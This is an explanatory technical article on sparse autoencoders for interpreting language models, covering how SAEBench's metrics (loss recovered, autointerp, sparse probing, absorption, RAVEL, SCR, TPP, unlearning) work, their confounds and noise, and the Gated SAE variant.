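# Tuning sparse autoencoders against SAEBench and similar public benchmarks

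## What a sparse autoencoder is and why scoring one is hard

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to study a larger one, usually a language model. It takes the numbers that the language model computes internally as it processes text and approximates them as a sum of a few parts from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each part stands for something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script, a DNA sequence or words that begin with S.

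Researchers have proposed many SAE designs since 2023 and compare them on public test suites, above all SAEBench. Nobody knows what parts make up a real model's activity, so these suites measure proxies for quality, and a design can score higher on a proxy without being better.

### From neurons to directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In the model's MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately, each number is the output of one neuron. A neuron often seems to stand for more than one concept, which makes the vector hard to interpret one number at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean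 text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition. A model can use more concepts than it has neurons, so training gives each concept its own direction, a particular combination of many neurons. The directions overlap a little, but the overlaps rarely cause problems because most concepts are absent from most tokens. On this view, an activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by a strength, and the task is to find the directions. There are more unknown strengths than numbers to infer them from, so the task is feasible only because nearly all the strengths are zero on any one token. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and studied one resulting set of 4,096 directions in detail.

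Researchers again disagree about whether individual neurons are hard to interpret. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job (a pole is the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation). Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reported that most neurons in a related model have a single dominant role, though some are polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reported that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. By contrast, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Across the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about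 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, which is a lot to read through even if every neuron is interpretable. If neurons are interpretable after all, the case for SAEs weakens, but telling a good SAE from a bad one remains just as hard.

### The basic design

The original SAE, which later designs modify, has an encoder and a decoder. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write it as follows:

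$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector. The encoder multiplies it by a weight matrix $W_E$, adds a bias $b_E$, and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result, $h$, has one entry for each latent, or unit of the SAE. A latent's row in the encoder determines whether it fires on a token and how strongly. Its column in the decoder matrix $W_D$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when it fires.

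Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the latents' strengths multiplied by $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse. Ideally the penalty would depend on the number of active latents, but that number changes only in whole steps and provides no useful gradient for training, so the sum of strengths is used instead. Training also holds the decoder directions at a fixed length. Otherwise, it could lower the penalty without switching off any latents, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate.

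A toy example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose the activation vector has two entries and the SAE has four latents, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0) and no bias. For a token with activation vector (3, 4), the first two latents could fire at strengths 3 and 4. The reconstruction is then exact, and with $\lambda$ at 0.1 the loss is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. The third latent could instead fire alone at strength 4.8. The reconstruction is then (2.88, 3.84), the squared error is 0.04, and the loss is 0.04 + 0.1 × 4.8 = 0.52. Training therefore pushes toward the single latent, even though its reconstruction is slightly worse.

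The dictionary size, or width, of an SAE is its number of latents, which is four in this example. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token. If one latent fires on each of two tokens and two fire on each of the next two, L0 is 1.5. A lower L0 means a sparser SAE. A latent is dead if it never fires, even over a large sample of text. If the latent with direction (−1, 0) is dead, the SAE has three working latents, though its dictionary size is still four.

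Real SAEs are far larger. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs with roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and aimed for L0 values between 20 and 640. In the widest, an L0 of 80 means that about one latent in 800 fires on a typical token. Dead latents are a persistent problem at these sizes. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset them during training, and Karvonen and colleagues found that avoiding them depended a good deal on the choice of starting weights.

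### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Researchers have justified most new SAE designs by reconstruction at a given sparsity. Of two SAEs with the same L0, they prefer the one that reconstructs activations more accurately. Karvonen and colleagues consider this test necessary but not sufficient. They give the extreme case of an SAE with infinitely many latents and an L0 of 1, which could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly. It would be a lookup table with a separate latent for each activation vector the model can produce. No latent would fire on two different vectors, so none would show what two inputs have in common.

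A finite SAE can also become sparser by giving combinations of features their own latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two latents, "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger SAE is sparser and reconstructs just as well, but it no longer has a latent for "blue".

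Larger dictionaries also produce feature splitting, in which one concept breaks into several narrower latents. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE, it became three latents: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. Splitting is not always a defect. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to identify, and for some purposes the pair is more useful than a single latent.

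Feature absorption is a more serious problem. Chanin and colleagues, who named it, examined Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. In one of these SAEs, latent 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S tokens it fires on, is 0.81 out of 1. Yet it doesn't fire on the token "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead.

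To test whether latent 1085 had taken over the first-letter information, they compared its decoder direction with that of a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise tokens starting with S. The latent's alignment with the probe was only about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short" it fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally does, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching it off affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. When they removed the probe's direction from the latent and repeated the test, the effect disappeared.

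This happens because of the sparsity penalty in the loss function. Every "short" token starts with S, so an SAE with a clean latent for each concept must fire two latents on it. If the "short" latent's decoder direction also includes the "starts with S" direction, that latent alone gives an equally good reconstruction with a smaller penalty. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model with four known features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could fire only alongside another, the general latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's direction became the sum of the two. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this arrangement, and they found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

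Absorption is therefore a flaw that improves the score for reconstruction at a given sparsity. It is also hard to spot by eye, because the tokens on which latent 6510 fires most strongly are words starting with S, as expected. This matters most to anyone who would use a latent to detect, say, deceptive behaviour, because they can't predict from its label which cases it will miss.

### Proxy metrics and the tuning loop

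No list of true features exists for a real language model, so we can't score an autoencoder by checking its latents against one. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their work, as test loss does in ordinary machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. Their first candidate, based on the total information in the autoencoder and the data, did not track how interpretable they found the features. Instead, they read features by hand, measured reconstruction error and how often features fired, and used toy models whose answers they knew.

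There may be no single correct list of features to find. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs on the decoder directions of other SAEs, and a latent for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and should depend on the task. Researchers therefore use proxy metrics, measurable scores that should rise when an SAE gets better. One example is how accurately one can identify a text's language from a few latents.

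SAEBench collects eight such metrics, which cover reconstruction, the interpretability of single latents, the detection of known concepts and the separation of one concept from another. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) released a beta version on 10 December 2024. Version 1.0 and a paper followed in March 2025, and the paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML that year. The developers also released more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, all trained on the same data in the same order, for comparison with new designs. They chose not to merge the metrics into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary. Chanin (2026), who co-authored SAEBench and is also its most thorough critic, called it the de facto standard in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* in May 2026.

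To use these scores, a researcher typically changes something small, such as the sparsity penalty, the activation function or a training setting, then trains SAEs with and without the change and runs the suite on both. The researcher keeps the version that scores higher, and later work builds on it. In the discussion below the forum announcement by Can, Karvonen and colleagues (2024), Adam Karvonen described nearly the same loop and thought it a good early target for automated AI research. The loop is cheap enough for this, since he put the cost of training six SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents and its own sparsity level, at around one dollar. Many small gains add up to real progress if the metrics rank SAEs correctly. Otherwise, researchers accumulate changes that only look like gains and discard real improvements that the scores missed.

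A winning score can mislead because of a confound, because of noise, or because the metric measures something other than quality.

A confound is some other difference between the SAEs that moves the score. Sparsity is the most common one. Many SAEBench metrics vary strongly with L0, so a design can score higher just because it settled at a different L0. Karvonen and colleagues advise training every design at several L0 values between 20 and 200 and comparing results across that range. Dead latents can also be a confound. In SAEBench's beta release, basic ReLU SAEs showed less absorption than other designs. After the developers improved the training method, the same design showed the most absorption. On inspection, Karvonen and colleagues came to believe that a high share of dead latents had produced the earlier result.

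SAE scores are noisy, meaning they vary even when nothing of interest has changed. The same SAE can score differently when the suite runs again with another random seed, and two SAEs trained with identical settings can score differently because they started from different random weights. The smaller the design change, the more easily noise can hide or imitate its effect. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) consider the benchmarks that run on real language models too noisy to tell improved designs apart.

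A metric can also be consistent and sensitive to differences between SAEs but still measure the wrong thing. Chanin points out that any arbitrary but repeatable function of the latents would pass tests for noise and sensitivity. Using more seeds would average out the noise, and matching L0 values would remove the main confound, but neither would expose such a metric. That requires SAEs whose true quality can be computed, which so far is possible only with synthetic activations built from features the researcher chose in advance.

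## How SAEBench turns an autoencoder into scores

To score an SAE, SAEBench runs text through the language model, collects the activation vectors at the SAE's layer and passes them through the SAE. Each metric then uses the latents, the reconstruction or both. The weights of the language model and the SAE stay fixed. Karvonen and colleagues leave out the special tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text, because some public SAEs were not trained on them.

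Loss recovered and autointerp need only ordinary text. The other six metrics measure how the SAE represents concepts that the evaluator chose in advance, such as the profession in a biography.

### Loss recovered

A language model's cross-entropy loss is its average surprise at the next token, so a lower loss means better prediction. SAEBench measures this loss with the original activation vectors ($H_{\text{orig}}$), with the SAE's reconstructions in their place ($H^*$) and with zeros in their place ($H_0$). The score is

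$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

The score is 1 if the model predicts as well from the reconstruction as from the original, and 0 if it predicts no better from the reconstruction than from zeros.

In an invented example, the loss is normally 2.5, rises to 12.5 with zeros and is 2.7 with the reconstruction. The score is (2.7 − 12.5) / (2.5 − 12.5) = 0.98. Because zeros raise the loss so much, the score falls only 0.02 below 1 even though prediction is clearly worse, so small differences in this score can matter.

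The text comes from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in sequences of 128 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues use 3,200 sequences for the loss and 32,000 for L0. One of their baselines shows why loss and L0 need to be read together. Principal component analysis (PCA), which re-expresses vectors along uncorrelated directions, reconstructs every activation vector perfectly, but nearly all its components are active on every token (about 2,300 in the language model Gemma-2-2B), so the result is no simpler than the original activations.

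### Autointerp

Autointerp measures whether a short description of a latent predicts when the latent fires. SAEBench randomly samples 1,000 latents that are not dead and records where they fire in 2 million tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection. For each latent, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reads passages where the latent fires, with the relevant tokens highlighted, and writes a description.

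The model then receives the description and 14 unmarked passages in random order. Two are the passages that activate the latent most strongly, two more are sampled with a preference for strong activation, and ten are chosen at random. The model predicts which passages activate the latent, and the score reflects how often it is right. A high score is meant to show that a person could rely on the latents' labels.

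A judge that always answered "no" would be right on 10 of the 14 passages, and so score 0.71, if the latent is silent on all ten random passages. Chanin ran the suite five times on a widely used Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and got an average of 0.82, which is only 0.11 higher.

Absorption would barely lower an autointerp score. For the latent that fires on words starting with S but not on "short", the four activating passages all fit the label "starts with S", and "short" could appear only by chance among the ten random passages. The evaluator can change the judge model, the number of latents and the mix of passages, but scores from different settings are not comparable.

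### Sparse probing and sae-probes

Sparse probing measures whether a concept is concentrated in a few latents. Each task is a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it is in French. SAEBench encodes each text, averages each latent's strength over the text's tokens and picks the k latents whose averages differ most between the "yes" and "no" examples. It then trains a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on those k latents alone and reports its accuracy on new texts.

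There are 35 such tasks from five datasets:

- Bias in Bios, a set of professional biographies, for professions
- Amazon Reviews, for product categories and sentiment
- Europarl, for languages
- GitHub, for programming languages
- AG News, for news topics

Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut to 128 tokens. For GitHub, Karvonen and colleagues skip the first 150 characters of each file, a rough way to avoid licence notices that might give the answer away.

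The main choice is k, the number of latents the probe uses. SAEBench reports results for k of 1, 2 and 5, and Karvonen and colleagues concentrate on 1 because people would most like to find a single latent for each concept. The choice affects the score a good deal. In Chanin's runs, the Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.756 with one latent and 0.871 with five. Karvonen and colleagues also compare SAEs with a probe on single entries of the raw activation vector. That probe scored 0.65 at the same layer.

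A high score does not show that the chosen latent is specific to its concept. Chanin points out that the classifier can set its own threshold for each latent, so weak firing on unrelated text lowers the score little. Neither this score nor the autointerp score depends on the decoder, so an SAE whose latents fire at the right times but add the wrong directions to the reconstruction would score just as well on both.

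After the SAEBench paper appeared, the developers added a second version called sae-probes. Its code comes from *SAE Probes Benchmark*, a software package based on the 2025 paper *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues. The procedure is broadly the same, with two changes.

It draws on 113 datasets with one binary task each, about three times as many tasks as the original's 35. The original tasks came from only five collections of text, so variety grew more than the number of tasks did. An SAE that happens to suit one collection therefore gains much less in its average score.

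Sae-probes also trains the classifier differently. It uses an L1 penalty, which pushes the classifier's weights toward zero and so discourages it from fitting chance patterns in the training texts. It chooses the penalty's strength by cross-validation, training on part of the data with several strengths, testing each on the held-out part and keeping the best. The original version fixes its classifier settings in advance, and a setting that suits one SAE may not suit another. With cross-validation, less of the difference between two SAEs' scores should come from the classifier.

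Sae-probes reports accuracy, F1 and AUC. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks "yes" examples above "no" examples. The evaluator again chooses k, and the package's example uses 1 and 16. The package can also train with few examples or with unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, but its documentation recommends the "normal" setting for benchmarking.

Scores from the two versions are not interchangeable. With five latents, the same Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.871 on the original and 0.806 on sae-probes. Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable of the six metrics in his audit, so a paper that reports only "sparse probing" should specify which version it used.

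### Absorption

The absorption score measures the extent to which other latents represent a token's first letter in place of the latents that should. SAEBench takes the tokens made of English letters from the language model's vocabulary and splits them, using 80% for training and the rest for testing.

For each letter, SAEBench first trains a probe on the raw activation vectors. For S, the probe's direction, $p$, stands in for the true "starts with S" direction. It then uses sparse probing to find the main latents for the letter. The best single latent always counts, and a further latent counts if adding it raises the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03, up to ten latents. This allows for harmless feature splitting, such as separate latents for "s" and "S".

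A test token counts as a case of absorption when the probe classifies it correctly, the main latents supply less of the letter direction than the activation vector contains, and other latents supply some of it. For such a token, the score is

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S_{\text{abs}}} a_i \, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in S_{\text{abs}}} a_i \, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in S_{\text{main}}} a_i \, d_i \cdot p}$$

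Here $a_i$ is how strongly latent $i$ fires and $d_i$ is its decoder direction, so $a_i \, d_i \cdot p$ is how much of the letter direction the latent adds. $S_{\text{main}}$ contains the main latents and $S_{\text{abs}}$ the absorbing ones. If the absorbing latents add 6 units and the main latents add 2, the score for that token is 6/8, or 0.75. If the main latents don't fire, the score is 1.

All other tokens score 0, and SAEBench averages over every test token that the probe gets right. The paper reports 1 minus this average, so that higher is better, as on the other metrics. Charts from the 2024 beta release show the absorption rate itself, where lower is better.

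Chanin and colleagues originally tested for absorption by switching off the suspected latent. That test stops working in later layers, because by then the model has moved the letter information to the token where it will answer. Measuring the letter direction works at every layer. It also detects partial absorption, in which the main latent still fires but too weakly, and cases where several latents share the absorbed part.

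The evaluator can require an absorbing latent to have a minimum cosine similarity with the letter direction (1 means that two directions are identical, 0 that they are unrelated) and to supply a minimum share of that direction. In the beta release, Karvonen and colleagues set these minimums to 0.025 and 40%. The paper's settings are −1 and 0, which every latent passes, with no limit on the number of absorbing latents. Any latent that adds even a little of the letter direction therefore counts. The final version catches more real absorption than the beta did, but it may also count accidental overlap.

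A high reported score is meant to show that general latents fire whenever they should. The score is based entirely on first letters, where the correct answer for every token is known, so it doesn't directly measure whether a latent for "mammal" fails to fire on pigs. Chanin left absorption out of his audit because it diagnoses one specific fault instead of measuring general quality.

### RAVEL

RAVEL measures whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity without changing its other facts. For example, after an edit, the model should complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan" but still give French as the language spoken in Paris.

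SAEBench takes cities and Nobel laureates from an existing dataset. The facts are country, continent and language for cities, and country of birth, field and gender for laureates. SAEBench keeps the 500 entities and 90 sentence templates on which the language model is most accurate, since a fact can't be edited if the model hasn't learned it.

To edit Paris, the evaluation encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE. It copies the values of some latents from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result and puts it back into the language model, which then completes the sentence. If a name covers several tokens, the evaluation edits only the last one.

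SAEBench chooses which latents to copy by training a mask, which is an on-or-off choice for each latent. Of the 7,000 training examples, half train the mask to change the target fact and half train it to preserve the other facts. SAEBench then tests the edits on 3,000 further examples.

The cause score is the rate at which the target fact changes as intended, and the isolation score is the rate at which the other facts stay unchanged. The main score, disentangle, is the average of the two. Chanin swaps the last two names in his description, calling the combined score isolation. But his numbers for the Gemma Scope SAE (0.655 for cause, 0.736 for isolation and 0.696 for disentangle) fit the definitions above.

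Averaging the cause and isolation scores makes a middling result hard to interpret. Leaving the activation vector untouched would score 0 on cause and close to 1 on isolation, for an average of about 0.5. An edit that changed every fact at once could reach about the same average with a high cause score and a low isolation score. The two component scores are therefore worth reporting too. As an upper reference point, Karvonen and colleagues trained a method that can learn its own directions for each fact instead of using an SAE's latents, and it scored 0.87.

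The mask is trained anew for each SAE, so the score depends partly on that training. The documentation for the software, *SAE Bench*, recommends using the same batch size (the number of examples processed at a time) for every SAE in a comparison, because batch size can change the trained mask. Chanin could run RAVEL only on Gemma-2-2B, because the code contains datasets only for that model.

### Spurious Correlation Removal

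SCR measures whether switching off a few latents can remove an unwanted concept from a classifier. It is based on SHIFT, a method by Samuel Marks and colleagues in which a person inspects the latents that influence a classifier and switches off those that look irrelevant to its task. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) automated the method and turned it into a score.

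One SCR task uses biographies of professors and nurses. The evaluation trains a probe only on male professors and female nurses, so the probe can classify them correctly by either profession or gender. It then tests the probe on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses, where a probe that relies on gender makes mistakes.

To find the latents for gender, the evaluation trains a second probe to recognise gender and gives each latent an attribution score:

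$$I = (d \cdot P)\,(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}})$$

The first factor is the product of the latent's decoder direction $d$ and the gender probe's weights $P$, which measures how much the latent changes the probe's output when it fires at strength 1. The second factor is the latent's average strength on biographies of one gender minus its average strength on biographies of the other. If the first factor is 0.5 and the averages are 4 and 1, the attribution is 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5. A latent with the same average strength for both genders has an attribution of 0, however much it affects the probe.

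The evaluation switches off the N latents with the largest attributions, positive or negative, and tests the biased profession probe again. The part of the activation vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place, so any change in accuracy comes from the missing latents. The score is

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy before the change and $A_{\text{abl}}$ its accuracy afterwards. $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession, without the bias.

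Suppose the biased probe is right on 62% of the balanced test set and the oracle on 94%. After the evaluation switches off the top latents for gender, the biased probe's accuracy rises to 70%. The score is then (0.70 − 0.62) / (0.94 − 0.62) = 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25, meaning the probe has recovered a quarter of the lost accuracy. If its accuracy had instead fallen to 58%, the score would have been −0.125. That could happen if the latents carried information about profession as well as gender.

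A high score is meant to show that the SAE holds the unwanted concept in a few latents that do little else. Karvonen and colleagues switch latents off rather than push them to extreme values because this is a stricter test. Switching off a few latents removes a concept only if they carry nearly all of it, but pushing them hard can change the model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many latents.

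SCR uses eight pairs of classes. Four are pairs of professions from Bias in Bios, with gender as the unwanted concept:

- professor and nurse
- architect and journalist
- surgeon and psychologist
- attorney and teacher

The other four are pairs of product categories from Amazon Reviews, such as books and CDs, with the reviewer's sentiment as the unwanted concept, so the whole score depends on removing just two concepts, gender and sentiment.

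In SHIFT, a person decides from a latent's examples whether it looks relevant, so they don't need gender labels. To automate this step, Karvonen and colleagues first used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge in their 2024 paper. Its agreement with human labels was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81, and SAEBench now uses attribution alone. This avoids running a judge model and the errors it makes, but the evaluation now finds the latents with a gender probe, which needs the gender labels that SHIFT did without. A high score therefore shows that the right latents exist, but doesn't show whether a person could have found them.

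The evaluator's main choice in computing SCR is N, the number of latents. SAEBench computes SCR for values of N up to 500, and its developers focus on 20, which is few enough for a person to check by hand. Chanin treats 10 as the standard value. On the Gemma Scope SAE, he measured an SCR of 0.287 with 10 latents, 0.363 with 20, 0.410 with 50 and 0.302 with 500. Papers that report SCR at different values of N are therefore reporting different quantities.

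There is no principled way to choose N. In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues raised it until the differences between SAEs became statistically significant, and they called finding the best value an open problem. They also cited the metric's ability to separate SAE designs as evidence that it worked, but they had chosen N partly to produce such a separation, which weakens that evidence.

### Targeted Probe Perturbation and unlearning

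SCR needs texts in which two concepts can go together, such as profession and gender, but TPP works on any set of texts sorted into classes. Karvonen and colleagues use five professions from Bias in Bios (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five product categories from Amazon Reviews.

For each class, the evaluation trains a probe that separates it from the others. It picks the N latents that push this probe most strongly toward "yes", switches them off and tests all the probes for that dataset. If the latents picked for the accountant class are specific to it, the accountant probe should get much worse and the dentist probe should barely change.

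The SAEBench paper prints the score as

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_{i,j} - A_j) - \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_{i,j} - A_j)$$

where $A_j$ is the normal accuracy of the probe for class $j$ and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy without the latents for class $i$. As printed, the formula gives a good SAE a negative score. If the intended probe loses 0.30 in accuracy and the others lose 0.05 on average, the result is −0.30 − (−0.05) = −0.25. Yet the paper's text treats a high score as good, and the published scores are positive.

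The sign in the formula is therefore a slip, which the 2024 paper contains as well. Chanin describes the calculation in terms of drops in accuracy, as the intended probe's drop minus the average drop of the others:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

In the example this gives 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. All TPP scores below follow this convention, so higher is better.

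Unlike SCR, TPP doesn't divide its score by an oracle's, so the two metrics have different scales. Guessing between two equally common answers is right about half the time, so a probe's accuracy can't fall by much more than 0.5. Most scores are close to zero at small N. The Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.037 with 10 latents removed, 0.069 with 20 and 0.400 with 500. Part of that rise comes from removing more of the SAE.

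SCR and TPP share their other settings: 4,000 training texts, 1,000 test texts, an L1 penalty of 0.001 and a training batch size of 16. Chanin found that the penalty and the batch size affect the scores, so results can't be compared with published ones if either is changed. He advises against using either metric at all.

To measure unlearning, SAEBench selects latents that fire often on hazardous biology text and rarely on Wikipedia articles, forces them to negative values whenever they fire, and measures how far the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions falls. It tries several settings for each SAE and reports the lowest accuracy on the biology questions among settings that leave the model at least 99% accurate on unrelated questions it could answer before.

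### Few concepts and shared datasets

An SAE in the SAEBench collection has up to about 65,000 latents, but the supervised scores depend on very few of them. Sparse probing with one latent per task uses at most 35. TPP with 20 latents per class switches off at most 200 across its ten classes. RAVEL covers six kinds of fact, and unlearning covers one subject. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that these metrics test only a fraction of each SAE and that the small number of concepts makes some of the scores noisy.

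The choice of concepts also favours those that are easy to label. Professions, product types, languages and first letters have clear answers and large labelled datasets. Many concepts that researchers would like to find in a language model, such as an intention to deceive, have neither, so an autoencoder design could improve on every supervised metric without getting better at representing them.

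The metrics also overlap. Sparse probing, SCR and TPP all use Bias in Bios and Amazon Reviews, and half of TPP's ten classes also appear in the SCR pairs. Absorption uses sparse probing to find its main latents. A design that happens to represent professions cleanly could therefore gain on three metrics, so wins on five of the eight metrics are not five independent pieces of evidence.

The language model also affects the scores, since an SAE can't find a concept that the model barely represents. Karvonen and colleagues saw different patterns on the supervised metrics in Pythia-160M than in the much larger Gemma-2-2B. They suspect that Pythia-160M represents spelling, professions and demographics more weakly, so they base their main comparisons on Gemma-2-2B.

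### What an evaluation costs and how to run one

*SAE Bench* gives running times for an SAE with about 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, using an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The setup time covers work that the evaluator does once and can reuse for other SAEs, such as computing activations and training probes.

| Metric | Labelled data | Minutes per SAE | Setup minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
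| Loss recovered and L0 | none | 9 | 0 |
| Autointerp | none | 9 | 0 |
| Sparse probing | 35 tasks from five datasets | 3 | 15 |
| sae-probes | 113 datasets | 5 | 25 |
| Absorption | first letters of tokens | 26 | 33 |
| RAVEL | cities and Nobel laureates | 45 | 45 |
| SCR | Bias in Bios, Amazon Reviews | 6 | 22 |
| TPP | Bias in Bios, Amazon Reviews | 2 | 5 |
| Unlearning | hazardous biology questions | 10 | 33 |

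The full suite takes about 115 minutes per SAE, plus 177 minutes of setup. The table in the SAEBench paper, which predates sae-probes, lists totals of 110 and 152 minutes. The paper's text gives totals of 65 and 107 minutes, which exclude RAVEL.

These times add up because a fair comparison needs several SAEs of each design. Evaluating one design at six levels of sparsity takes about 14 and a half hours, including setup, and repeating the evaluation with other random seeds adds to that. A researcher tuning many small changes will be tempted to run only the quick metrics. RAVEL takes about 40% of the time per SAE, while SCR and TPP, the two metrics Chanin advises against, take eight minutes together.

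Karvonen and colleagues advise comparing designs across L0 values from 20 to 200. This helps avoid mistaking the effects of sparsity or chance for a better design, since a fluke is unlikely to repeat at every value. In the blog post accompanying the beta release, they also recommended testing several layers, because the best sparsity for sparse probing differed between layers.

SAEBench also calls for directly comparable baselines, meaning SAEs that differ from the new one only in the change being tested. Its public collection can supply these because all its SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens of the Pile with the same learning rate and batch size. The scores and training scripts are also public, so a researcher can change one thing and compare the result with existing baselines. Gemma Scope SAEs are unsuitable for this comparison because they were trained on different data, for longer,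 and on passages of a different length. Any of these differences could explain a gap in scores between a Gemma Scope SAE and a new one.

SAEBench advises against merging the metrics into one score, partly because they differ in scale and noise. The Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.069 on TPP with 20 latents and 0.871 on sparse probing with five. In a plain average, halving its TPP score would lower the result only as much as a drop of about 0.035 in probing accuracy. Rescaling the metrics would change their relative influence, but the evaluator would still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

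## How the competing variants work

SAEBench compares the basic ReLU design and six modifications of it. Each modification changes the rule that determines which latents fire, the training loss, or both. All seven use the same kind of decoder.

### Gated and P-annealing

The basic loss penalises how strongly each latent fires, but sparsity depends only on whether it fires. Training therefore makes latents fire more weakly than accurate reconstruction requires, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose an activation vector contains one concept at strength 1, and one latent's direction matches it exactly. If the latent fires at strength $f$, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the SAE reconstructs the concept at strength 0.5, and it is no sparser because the latent still fires.

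Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, used this example to motivate the Gated SAE. The encoder has two jobs, deciding whether a latent fires and estimating how strongly, and only the first needs a penalty. The Gated SAE calculates them separately:

$$\pi_{\text{gate}} = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_D) + b_{\text{gate}}$$

$$h = \mathbb{1}[\pi_{\text{gate}} > 0] \odot \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_D) + b_{\text{mag}})$$

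The first factor of $h$ is 1 where the gate is open and 0 where it is closed. The second factor is the strength, and $\odot$ multiplies the two elementwise. Each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ is the matching row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ times a learned positive number, so the design adds only two parameters per latent.

An on-or-off gate provides no gradient, so the loss works on the gate values $\pi_{\text{gate}}$ instead:

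$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\text{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}})\|_1 + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}}))\|_2^2$$

The penalty now applies to the gate values but not the strengths. The third term requires the positive gate values to give a good reconstruction by themselves, which trains the gates to open on the right tokens. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the real decoder doesn't adapt to the shrunken gate values. Because the decoder runs twice, each training step takes about 50% more compute, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the basic SAEs 50% more latents to keep the comparison fair.

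Removing shrinkage should raise loss recovered at a given L0. It should also help on SCR and TPP, because both keep the SAE's reconstruction error in place when latents are switched off. If a latent for gender fires at 0.5 when the concept has strength 1, switching it off removes only half of the concept and leaves the rest in the error. Sparse probing and autointerp should gain less, because a classifier can rescale a weak latent and autointerp scores depend only on whether the latent fires.

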